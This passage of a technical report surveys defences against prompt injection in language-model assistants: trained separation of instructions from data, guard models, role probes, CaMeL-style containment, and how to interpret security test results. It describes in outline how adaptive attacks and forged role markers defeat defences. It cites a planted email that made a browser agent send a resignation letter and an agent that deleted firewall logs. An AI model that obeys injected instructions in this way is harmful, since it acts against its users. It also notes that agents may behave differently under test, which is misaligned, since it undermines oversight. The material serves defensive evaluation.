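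These results only weakly support the explanation that missing examples cause the failures. Adding examples changed the models' behaviour, but not in the selective way we would expect if that explanation were right. On Llama, training on unaltered requests produced the same two falls, so they can't be attributed to the misspelt examples. A method that adjusts more of the model's weights might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

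The retest must also examine replies, because measuring only the refusal signal can show an improvement even when the model refuses few harmful requests. In a pilot run, the researchers trained models on the preferred replies in a public safety dataset, and the share of refusals that the search could reverse fell from 78–92% to 25–55%. Yet the trained models refused only 8–17% of harmful requests, because the dataset's preferred reply is the less harmful of two and often still answers part of the question.

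A separate guard model gave the best balance in this work between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests. With Llama-Guard-3 screening the input, attack success fell from 37% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 7% on Mistral-7B, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.8 points on each. A safety reminder in the Llama model's system message cut attack success to 11% but raised those refusals from 7.2% to 25.6%. The guard has 8 billion parameters, so running it takes about as much compute as running the models it protects. The attack also made random changes rather than searching for text that the guard would miss, so an operator still needs to attack the guard and the main model together.

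### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Training against injections can replace one wrong rule for identifying roles with another. In the small models of Edelman and colleagues, training against misleading content led the models to trust forged markers. Their first stage of training had included typed role labels without reserved tokens in 10% of conversations. The later training added examples of user-style text inside tool messages, with the correct response, but no forged markers, so it never penalised trusting them.

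The same problem appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which both misleading content and forged markers had fooled completely. They trained one copy against each kind of injection and held back some examples of both for testing. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Training against forged markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training against misleading content raised accuracy to 36.2% under a few styles of forged marker, but did not help against forged markers in Qwen's own style. Both copies would have passed a retest that used only the kind of injection they were trained on.

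Three related defences train a model to separate instructions from data. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), StruQ puts trusted commands and untrusted data into separate fields marked with reserved tokens, and trains the model to follow only the commands in the trusted field. SecAlign and its successor Meta SecAlign use preference training, in which the preferred reply carries out the user's task and the rejected reply follows the injected instruction.

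On its developers' tests, Meta SecAlign looks both effective and cheap. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) gives results for Qwen3.6-27B, where training cut attack success on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2%. The share of user tasks that the model completed fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%. These attacks were fixed in advance, though, and later evaluations with adaptive attackers gave very different results:

- *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compares the defence's reported 2% attack success on AgentDojo's fixed attacks with 96% for a search in the same setting. In most attempts against StruQ and similar defences, an attacker trained by trial and error succeeded by imitating system messages.
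- *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes an attack that uses access to the model's internals. Against StruQ, it made the model print a fixed word in 10 of 12 test examples on Mistral and 8 of 17 on Llama-3. The samples are small, but StruQ should have prevented this outcome in every case.
- In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new algorithms for computing attack text, using other models and unrelated goals. The best of them succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the strongest tuned version of the existing methods.

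The last result also means that an adaptive test can go out of date even if the defended model does not change, because attack methods improve.

*SecPO* (2026) describes a newer method that builds an adaptive attacker into training, generating injections against the model as it learns. Adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 9.2% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B trained this way, compared with 92.6% for the same model trained with Meta SecAlign. The developers saved the injections and reused them to train a larger model, so they didn't have to generate them again. These results come from the method's own developers, as did the 2% for Meta SecAlign, so a buyer should wait for an outside team to attack the new method.

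Two retests suit these defences particularly well. *LocalAlign* includes the first, which replaces the reserved separators with forged ones with similar input vectors. The second compares matched and split encodings, as in the tests of control tokens. Zhan and colleagues suggest running it on models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, where it could show whether training has removed the extra influence of reserved markers or only taught the model to recognise familiar attacks.

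### Attaching the role to every token

A chat template marks a role only at the start of a message, so the model has to carry that information forward through everything that follows. Role embeddings attach it to each token instead. For token t in a message with role r, the model receives

x = E(t) + R(r)

where E(t) is the token's usual input vector and R(r) is a second learned vector for the role. The word "cat" on the library's page would arrive as row 6 plus the tool vector, and the same word from the visitor as row 6 plus the user vector. An attacker who types a forged marker changes only the tokens, and the serving software still adds the tool vector to all of them.

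This gives the model a reliable cue, but the model may not use it, because the style of the text can still mislead it. The model also needs training with the new vectors, and the serving software has to supply a role for every token. Other proposals leave numerical gaps between the positions of different messages, or feed each role to the model as a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues note that the published work on these designs reports better resistance to injections but includes no tests with forged special tokens. An operator considering such a model should therefore run all four forms of the role-confusion test on it, including a user-style request after a forged marker.

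### Detecting confusion inside the model

The serving software can always identify which text came from a tool. If a role probe finds that the model represents part of that text as a user's message, the software can stop the model before it acts. Edelman and colleagues built a detector that works this way. They trained their probes on artificial conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens, so the probes could not learn from content and the training data contained no injections.

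They compared these probes with three others on new kinds of role spoofing, at false-positive rates from 0% to 1%. One of the three was the best of more than 100 versions of the earlier probes by Ye and colleagues, and the other two were trained directly on injections. The new probes caught the most attacks and separated clean from injected cases almost perfectly. They also worked on the injections that had led models to give false answers about who said what. The test counted only injections that had succeeded at least once in eight runs, a sensible choice for a detector of successful spoofing. The probes add little computation, but they can't detect an injection that works without imitating another role.

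Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high. Suppose the library's assistant reads 10,000 tool results a day and ten of them contain an injection. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 110 alarms, of which about 100 are false. At a rate of 0.1%, it raises about ten false alarms, so about half of its alarms are real. The operator needs to measure the rate on the application's own pages and emails, because unusual but harmless text may trigger the probe more often there than in the test data.

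There are also doubts about what detectors of this kind measure. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five methods that read a model's internal state and ran them on two open-weight models, each with 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs. They scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a random injection gets a higher score than a random harmless input. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. They calculated this separately for injections that the model had obeyed and injections that it had not. Three of the methods gave these results:

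| Method and model | Obeyed injections | Other injections |
|---|---|---|
| Role probe, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Role probe, Gemma-4-26B | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma-4-26B | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma-4-26B | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker measures whether the model's attention moves away from the original instruction, while PIShield uses a classifier trained to recognise whether an injection is present. Both score 0.79 overall on the Qwen model, so an operator who saw only that score would not know that Attention Tracker mostly finds attacks that succeed, while PIShield mostly finds attacks that would have failed anyway.

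The role probe's scores here are far below the near-perfect separation Edelman and colleagues report, but the results don't conflict. Gupta and Tembey adapted the earlier type of probe, measured how strongly text resembled a system message rather than a user message, and included many injections that imitate no role. Their attackers also never saw the detectors' scores. A retest should therefore report obeyed and failed injections separately, at a false-positive rate the operator can accept, and include a tester who adapts to the detector's output.

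Detection helps only if the software acts on it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps where a probe had correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B. In 47% of those steps, the model's output described the risk, but the model still took no defensive action.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

None of these repairs guarantees that the model will ignore an injection, so the surrounding software should limit the damage when it doesn't. CaMeL is a design of this kind. It divides the work between two models and a program that runs their instructions, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describe:

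1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps and the tools to use.
2. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where every value came from, and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

Suppose the library's visitor asks the assistant to email Saturday's hours to a friend. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the page, has the quarantined model extract the hours, looks up the friend's address in the visitor's contacts and sends the message. An instruction on the page to send the visitor's borrowing record to a stranger can't add a step to this program. If text from the page ended up in the address field, the interpreter could block the message because it tracks where each value came from.

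The protection doesn't depend on the injection's encoding or spelling, so it covers the token-level attacks that the other repairs leave open. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the page can still mislead the quarantined model into extracting the wrong hours or adding "Howdy, partner!" to them, and the friend would then receive that text.

The design makes an assistant less useful for tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text. For example, it prevents the assistant from doing whatever the latest email requests, even when the user asks for that. On AgentDojo, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injections with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. AgentDojo's tasks may differ a great deal from an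 operator's own, so operators should run a sample of real requests with and without the restrictions and compare how many the assistant completes.

The retest should assume that the attacker has already fooled the quarantined model. The tester replaces that model's output by hand with the most harmful value an attacker could choose, such as a stranger's address, and confirms that the interpreter blocks the call. The tester should also check that untrusted values are still treated as untrusted after they are stored. For example, if the assistant saves text from the web page in a note and reads the note the next day, the interpreter must still treat that text as untrusted.

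## Whether a language model can be tested like other software components

An ordinary software test is informative only under certain assumptions. Checking that an interpreter blocks a forbidden email is a test of this kind. Sending 300 prompt injections to the model behind the interpreter is different, because a language model meets few of those assumptions.

### What a component test assumes

Suppose the library's website has a function that charges 10 cents a day for an overdue book, up to a maximum of $5. A programmer tests it with 0, 1, 50 and 51 days and gets $0, $0.10, $5 and $5. These four results justify confidence in every other number of days because the programmer has:

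- a specification, which is the fee rule;
- a way to recognise a wrong output, which testers call an oracle (here, working out the fee by hand);
- groups of inputs that behave alike, since the same line of code handles 2 days and 49;
- a measure of coverage, since a tool can confirm that the tests ran every line;
- a fixed version, since the function that passed the tests is the one that visitors use.

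A language model has only a partial specification. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that developers often want a model to be helpful, harmless or unbiased, which is hard to turn into exact checks. But some requirements, such as "Never email a borrowing record to anyone but the cardholder", are as precise as the fee rule, and many security requirements concern actions of this sort.

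The same division applies to recognising a wrong output. A program can check the recipient of an email or search a reply for "Howdy, partner!", but somebody has to judge whether a reply is harmful. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists substitutes for an exact check: a second model as judge, a score for how similar the reply is to a reference answer, or a vote among several candidate replies. Each substitute can be wrong, as the disagreements between automatic judges showed, so testers have to test it too.

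Groups of similar inputs are a harder problem. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows this many sequences of ten tokens:

128,000¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁵¹

A machine that ran a billion tests a second would need about 4 × 10³⁴ years to try every sequence of ten tokens. Typed text can't produce some of these sequences, but real prompts are far longer than ten tokens.

A component can be testable even if it has too many possible inputs to try them all. A program that adds three 64-bit whole numbers has even more possible inputs, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, but a programmer can test it with a handful because the same instructions handle every input. Nobody can pick out a group of prompts and show in the same way that a language model will treat them alike. A reader would group "cat" with "c at", but the toy tokenizer gives them no ids in common.

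The usual measure of coverage, how much of the code the tests run, is useless for a model that uses all its weights for every token, because the single prompt "hello" already runs practically all the code. Ma and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of meaning instead. One way is to convert the test prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, sort these into clusters and check that every cluster contains some tests. This can reveal that the tests neglect a topic, such as overdue books, but not that they neglect an encoding, because two encodings of the same text have the same meaning and would fall in the same cluster.

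Testers can keep a downloaded model fixed, but a hosted one may change without notice. An agent (a model that plans and takes actions by itself) may also behave differently because somebody is testing it. Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn of this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend varying the conditions of an evaluation, including its timing and whether other agents are present. They add that identical-looking prompts can lead to different actions because of random sampling, differences in the surrounding context or changes in the environment.

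These problems don't affect the whole application equally. Ma and colleagues divide it into three layers:

| Layer | Examples in the library's assistant | How far ordinary testing goes |
|---|---|---|
| System shell | Fetching pages, parsing replies, calling tools | Unit, integration and load tests work as usual |
| Prompt orchestration | Combining the system message, the question and the fetched page | Tests of the logic still work, but testers also have to judge meaning |
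| Inference core | The model, its serving software and its sampling settings | Testers need statistical methods |

Ma and colleagues observe that testers usually treat the inference core as a black box. This approach would miss the token audit, an exact test of deterministic software inside that layer. Many faults also arise between layers, as when the shell encodes text safely but a server then re-encodes it unsafely. Testing each layer alone would not catch such faults.

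### How developers test in practice

*Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) stud­ies how people cope with these difficulties. It analyses 99 reports by students on a third-year software course, whose 21 teams had each built and deployed an application with a language model as a core feature, such as a meal planner or a book recommender. ChatGPT extracted relevant statements from the reports, and two researchers checked every one.

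The most common method was exploratory testing by hand, in which students tried different prompts with a goal or a plan. Ad hoc testing, with no plan and usually no record, was the next most common. A smaller group wrote test cases in advance. Some teams automated tests of the code around the model, and fewer teams automated tests of the whole chain from database to screen. Most teams combined several methods.

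Students complained that the same input gave different outputs and that small changes in wording had large effects. They also couldn't always tell whether a reply was wrong or only unexpected. Some therefore checked the format of a reply rather than its content, and had the application retry when the format was wrong. Both methods are sensible for ordinary faults but weak against attacks, because a correctly formatted reply can still end with "Howdy, partner!", and each retry is another chance for an injection in the same prompt to work.

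The participants were students rather than professionals, so the study can't show how companies test. The researchers describe five main challenges, none of which concerns a deliberate attack. But the course had taught the students automated testing and graded them on it, and most still relied on trying prompts by hand. When a supplier claims to have tested an application, a buyer should therefore ask for the list of inputs and the number of times each was run, because people who test ad hoc rarely keep these records.

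### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test avoids the need for a known correct answer by comparing outputs with each other. The tester runs a source input, changes it in a defined way to get a follow-up input, runs that too, and checks whether a required relation holds. In the general form that Zheng and colleagues give in their survey, the relation covers n inputs and their outputs from a system f:

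R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

For example, a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. The relation to test is f(x₁) = f(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two sentences and f gives the program's label. If the labels differ, at least one must be wrong, so the tester has found a fault without needing to know the correct label.

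This works only if the relation must hold. The two sentences should share a label when there are three labels, but they need not when the program awards one to five stars. Critics can raise the same objection to most changes of wording.

The comparison of behaviour across encodings is a metamorphic test too. Its relation, "same bytes, other encoding, same behaviour", is less open to that dispute, because the text doesn't change. If t is the canonical tokenization of a request, t′ a non-canonical one and b the probability of some behaviour, such as a refusal, the relation is

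|b(t) − b(t′)| ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance that the tester sets in advance.

The relation has to compare probabilities because single replies vary. Suppose the assistant declines 90% of the time under both encodings. One run of each will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and a tester who compared single runs would wrongly report each disagreement as a violation. Suppose instead that the assistant declines in 190 of 200 runs with the canonical encoding, and in 170 of 200 runs that each use a different random encoding. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so it exceeds a tolerance of 2 points even at the low end.

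The relation must not cover reserved tokens, because the model should treat a real role marker differently from the same letters in ordinary tokens. The library's operator could use relations like these:

| Change to the input | Required relation |
|---|---|
| Split the words of a request into other ordinary tokens | The assistant declines as often as before |
| Misspell a word in a request that the policy forbids | The assistant declines as often as before |
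| Add a typed role marker to a fetched page | The assistant calls the same tools as before |
| Move an instruction from the user's message to a fetched page | The assistant stops following it |

The last row requires a change instead of stability, and it assumes the stricter rule under which web pages have no authority.

A metamorphic test can't detect an error that affects every version equally. If the assistant reveals the borrowing record under all encodings, the first relation holds and the test passes. The tester therefore also needs some cases with a known correct outcome.

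### Searching for failures

A tester can also let a program look for inputs that cause failures, as Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, did for applications that include an in-car assistant from BMW. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Eight features of a prompt with five possible values each give 390,625 combinations, which would take over 22 days at five seconds per test. Their program searches selectively:

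1. It describes each test as a list of features covering content, style and disturbances, for example a bar with Italian food, a polite tone and filler words.
2. A language model turns the list into a sentence, such as a request for directions.
3. The application replies, and a scoring function that includes a language model as judge rates the reply.
4. The program keeps the lists that led to the worst scores, exchanges features between them, changes a few at random and repeats the process.

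In the same amount of time, the search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods, and up to 4.3 times as many. On unsafe questions, 27% of its tests produced a failure on GPT-5-Chat and 80% on Mistral 7B. Visitors would see failures less often, since the search is designed to move toward inputs that cause them.

One of the other methods, ASTRAL, is designed to cover combinations of features evenly. It did better than random testing and a simpler combinatorial method on only two of six models, so covering more combinations did not reliably find failures.

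A search that finds more failures than random testing can still find fewer kinds of failure. When the researchers grouped similar failures, random testing on Mistral 7B found failures in 92% of the groups, and the search in only 82%. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were harder to find, the search reached 98% and random testing 96%. A tester who needs to know how many separate weaknesses exist should therefore also run some random tests.

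The judge is another limitation. Its F1 score, which is 1 when a judge flags every failure and nothing else, was 0.79 for the safety questions and 0.71 for navigation. The navigation check used only 30 pairs of questions and answers, rated by ten people at BMW. Because the search follows the judge's scores, it may favour replies that the judge wrongly marks as bad. People should therefore check a sample of the failures it reports. A search for injections that trigger a forbidden tool call avoids this problem, because software can recognise the call exactly.

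### The case for statistical testing

Testers who use all of these methods can still disagree about what a passed test proves. The most optimistic start from the fact that a model with fixed weights, tokenizer, template and serving settings is a fixed component. Its replies vary, but the probability of each kind of reply to a given input stays the same, apart from small effects of rounding. A tester can estimate that probability, and the margin of error shrinks with more runs. Testing a component that behaves randomly therefore takes more runs, but it is still possible. Ma and colleagues argue that uncertainty makes systematic observation more important.

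The strongest support for this view comes from comparisons. Running the same 400 cases in different encodings on Llama-3.1 produced an identity gap of about 58 points. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, though no one could have predicted it by reading the model's weights.

Statistical tests also work well for accidental failures. If the library wants to know how often ordinary spelling mistakes cause its assistant to fail, it can test the assistant on a random sample of real questions from its logs. The result will apply to next month's visitors as long as they write in much the same way.

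### The case that passed tests prove little about security

Testing on random texts can estimate how often an assistant will fail with ordinary visitors, but not with an attacker, who looks for texts that make it fail. Suppose one page text in a million makes the assistant obey a planted instruction. A tester who draws 3,000 texts at random has a 99.7% chance of seeing no success, and would correctly report a rate below one in a thousand. But an attacker who finds one working text can put it on every page.

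Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the problem with the telephone network of the 1960s, in which a 2,600-hertz tone on the line gave the caller free calls. The phone company could change its control tones or keep them secret, but it could not get rid of this class of attack until the 1980s, when it moved commands to a separate channel from voices. Schneier argues that language models also mix data and commands, and that nobody can separate them because responding to data is what makes the models useful. He concludes that defenders can stop individual attacks but not the whole class. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, also compares attacks on language models to control signals that share a line with the conversation.

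In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) writes that no number of automated tests can make him certain that users won't find a wording he didn't predict, and that a defence that works in 99% of cases only delays the attacker. He adds that every model upgrade means starting again, because the new version may interpret prompts in ways that create new vulnerabilities. Rerunning saved attacks doesn't solve this. Testers chose those attacks because they worked on the old model, so even if they all fail on the new one, other attacks may still work.

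OpenAI's own results support this view. It reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful injection in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red had not been trained on these scenarios or goals. A company that relied only on the human testers would have found no successful attack in most of the scenarios that GPT-Red broke.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained by trial and error against the company's browser agent. The attacker could try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and improve the text before submitting it. It found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. In one attack, a planted email contained instructions to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an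 out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation instead. OpenAI concludes that prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging" and is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Schneier's argument about guarantees is convincing, but he is too optimistic when he calls individual attacks easy to prevent once people know about them. After the safe encoder blocked real role markers on Llama-3.1, a search for substitutes still succeeded in 92.2% of cases. In normal service, input affects a model's calculation but not its weights, although Schneier writes that models modify themselves in response to input. Testers can therefore return to the same model and measure it again.

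The argument also applies only to tests the model passes. One successful attack proves that an attack exists, whatever the test set looked like. An adaptive test with a stated number of attempts shows what an attacker with at least those resources can do, but a better-equipped attacker may do more.

### The case for testing the system around the model

If nobody can prove that the model will resist an attack, the operator can assume that it won't and test whether the surrounding software limits the damage. David C recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection, and advises them to look for suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

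The tester can extend the retest for CaMeL by replacing the whole model with a small program that returns whatever tool calls the tester chooses. This restores most of the assumptions behind ordinary testing. The rule about borrowing records is then an exact specification, the recipient's address determines whether the software has failed, and a coverage tool can confirm that the tests ran every branch of the permission check.

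David C repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: a model that reads text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Anybody might have written a web page that the library's assistant reads. The operator can test whether the software enforces this rule by having the stand-in program read a page and then request each tool in turn. The software should refuse every tool that the library wouldn't give to a stranger.

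The agencies' guidance includes two invented incidents that suggest further tests. In one, a customer-support agent receives broad permissions when it starts and keeps relying on them after an attacker takes over one of its components. A test that withdraws a permission during a session, then requests the tool again, would expose this fault. In the other, an agent that installs security updates also follows an instruction to delete the firewall's logs, because its permissions allow it. The permission check would pass every test because the software correctly enforces a bad rule, so somebody has to review the rules as well as their enforcement.

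Permission checks don't stop a page with injected instructions from making the assistant give the wrong opening hours, so the operator still has to estimate the rate of such errors statistically.

Public advice from 2025 and 2026 combines testing with containment. The six agencies recommend adversarial testing (red teaming) and repeated evaluation throughout development, but they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In a passage that Cybersecurity Dive quotes, they advise organisations to assume, until evaluation methods mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containing risks and reversing mistakes. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) referred organisations to this advice and described safeguards such as live monitoring, action logs and ways to halt an agent.

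When an application can take harmful actions, tests of the software around the model should count most, because passing them depends least on guessing what an attacker will write. Statistical tests are better for comparing versions and measuring ordinary faults. When the reply itself is harmful, as with a jailbreak, a permission check cannot replace an adaptive test of the model.

### Reading a release report

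Suppose the supplier of the library's assistant sends this invented report with a new release:

- **Encoder tests:** 20 control tokens, typed into text on four routes, produced no reserved ids in 80 tests.
- **Fixed injections:** 0 of 300 succeeded.
- **Adaptive attempts:** 12 of 50 succeeded.

The line on encoder tests supports the exact claim that these 20 typed tokens don't become control tokens on these four routes. The encoder is deterministic, so the result will stay the same until somebody changes the software or its settings. The bound for zero successes doesn't apply, because the 80 tests are not a random sample. The remaining risk is that the list is incomplete, for example because it omits tool tokens or a fifth route through email attachments. The line also doesn't show that the model ignores the typed tokens when they are encoded as ordinary text.

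If a fixed set of injections produces no successes in 300 trials, the bound for zero successes still allows a true success rate of about 1% for injections like those in the set, or about 10% if the trials consist of 30 injections, each tried on ten pages. The result is poor evidence of resistance if the assistant can't carry out the same instructions for a real user, or if the injections also fail on an unprotected model.

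The 12 successes in 50 adaptive attempts prove that an attacker with up to 50 attempts can make this release follow planted instructions, but not that attackers will succeed 24% of the time. If 50 testers working separately made one attempt each, a standard 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 14% to 37%. If one tester made all 50 in sequence, each attempt built on the last, so the interval has no clear meaning and the number of attempts before the first success is more useful. The 12 successes may also be variations on a single weakness, so the report should group them by weakness.

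The last two lines don't conflict, because the adaptive attacker adjusted to the defence while the fixed injections stayed the same. Combining them gives 12 successes in 350 attempts, or 3.4%, which isn't the success rate of either kind of attack. The supplier could also lower that figure by adding more fixed injections that fail.

The report therefore supports "typed markers do not become control tokens on the tested routes, and the release resists our list of known injections", but contradicts "the release is secure against prompt injection". It also omits the most important information for the decision, which is what the 12 successful attempts could make the software do. If they only added a greeting to replies, and tests with a stand-in for the model show that the software blocks every forbidden call, the library might accept the release. If the assistant can email borrowing records and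 nobody has tested those limits, the library should reject it.

### Which versions to record

Each line of the report describes one combination of software. To make the results usable later, the supplier has to record every part that could change them:

| Record | Tests to repeat after a change |
|---|---|
| Model weights, or the provider's exact version name and the test date | Fixed injections and a new adaptive search |
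| Tokenizer files, including added tokens and which of them count as special | Encoder tests, then all injection tests |
| Chat template | Encoder tests, then all injection tests |
| Serving software and its settings for special tokens, reasoning, temperature and reply length | Encoder tests, then all injection tests |
| System message, tools and the format of tool results | All injection tests |
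| Tool permissions and the rules that enforce them | Tests with a stand-in for the model |
| Guard model and its threshold | Injection tests through both models, and harmless messages |
| Injection set, attack tool, number of attempts and judge | The old release too, if the report compares the two |

The tokenizer and the template need separate entries because they are usually separate files, and someone can update either one without changing the weights or the model's name. A version name alone therefore isn't enough to identify a downloaded model. The supplier should record a fingerprint of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents do.

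The operator can also save the token ids of a few complete conversations and check after every update that the same conversations still produce them. In the toy example, "cat" must still give 6, and the template must still insert a 7 at the start of each message. This is an ordinary regression test with an exact expected output. It takes seconds, and it detects changes that would otherwise appear only as an unexplained shift in the attack success rate.

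The agencies recommend keeping versions so that an operator can return an agent to a state known to work. To do that, the operator has to restore all the recorded parts together, because the old weights with a new template would be a combination nobody has tested.

Customers of a hosted model can't fingerprint the weights, and the provider may replace them. OpenAI gave all users of its Atlas browser a newly trained model after its automated attacker found new injections. Such an update may well improve security, but earlier test results no longer apply to the product. A customer can repeat a fixed set of injections on a schedule to look for changes, but also needs a new adaptive test whenever the provider announces a new version.
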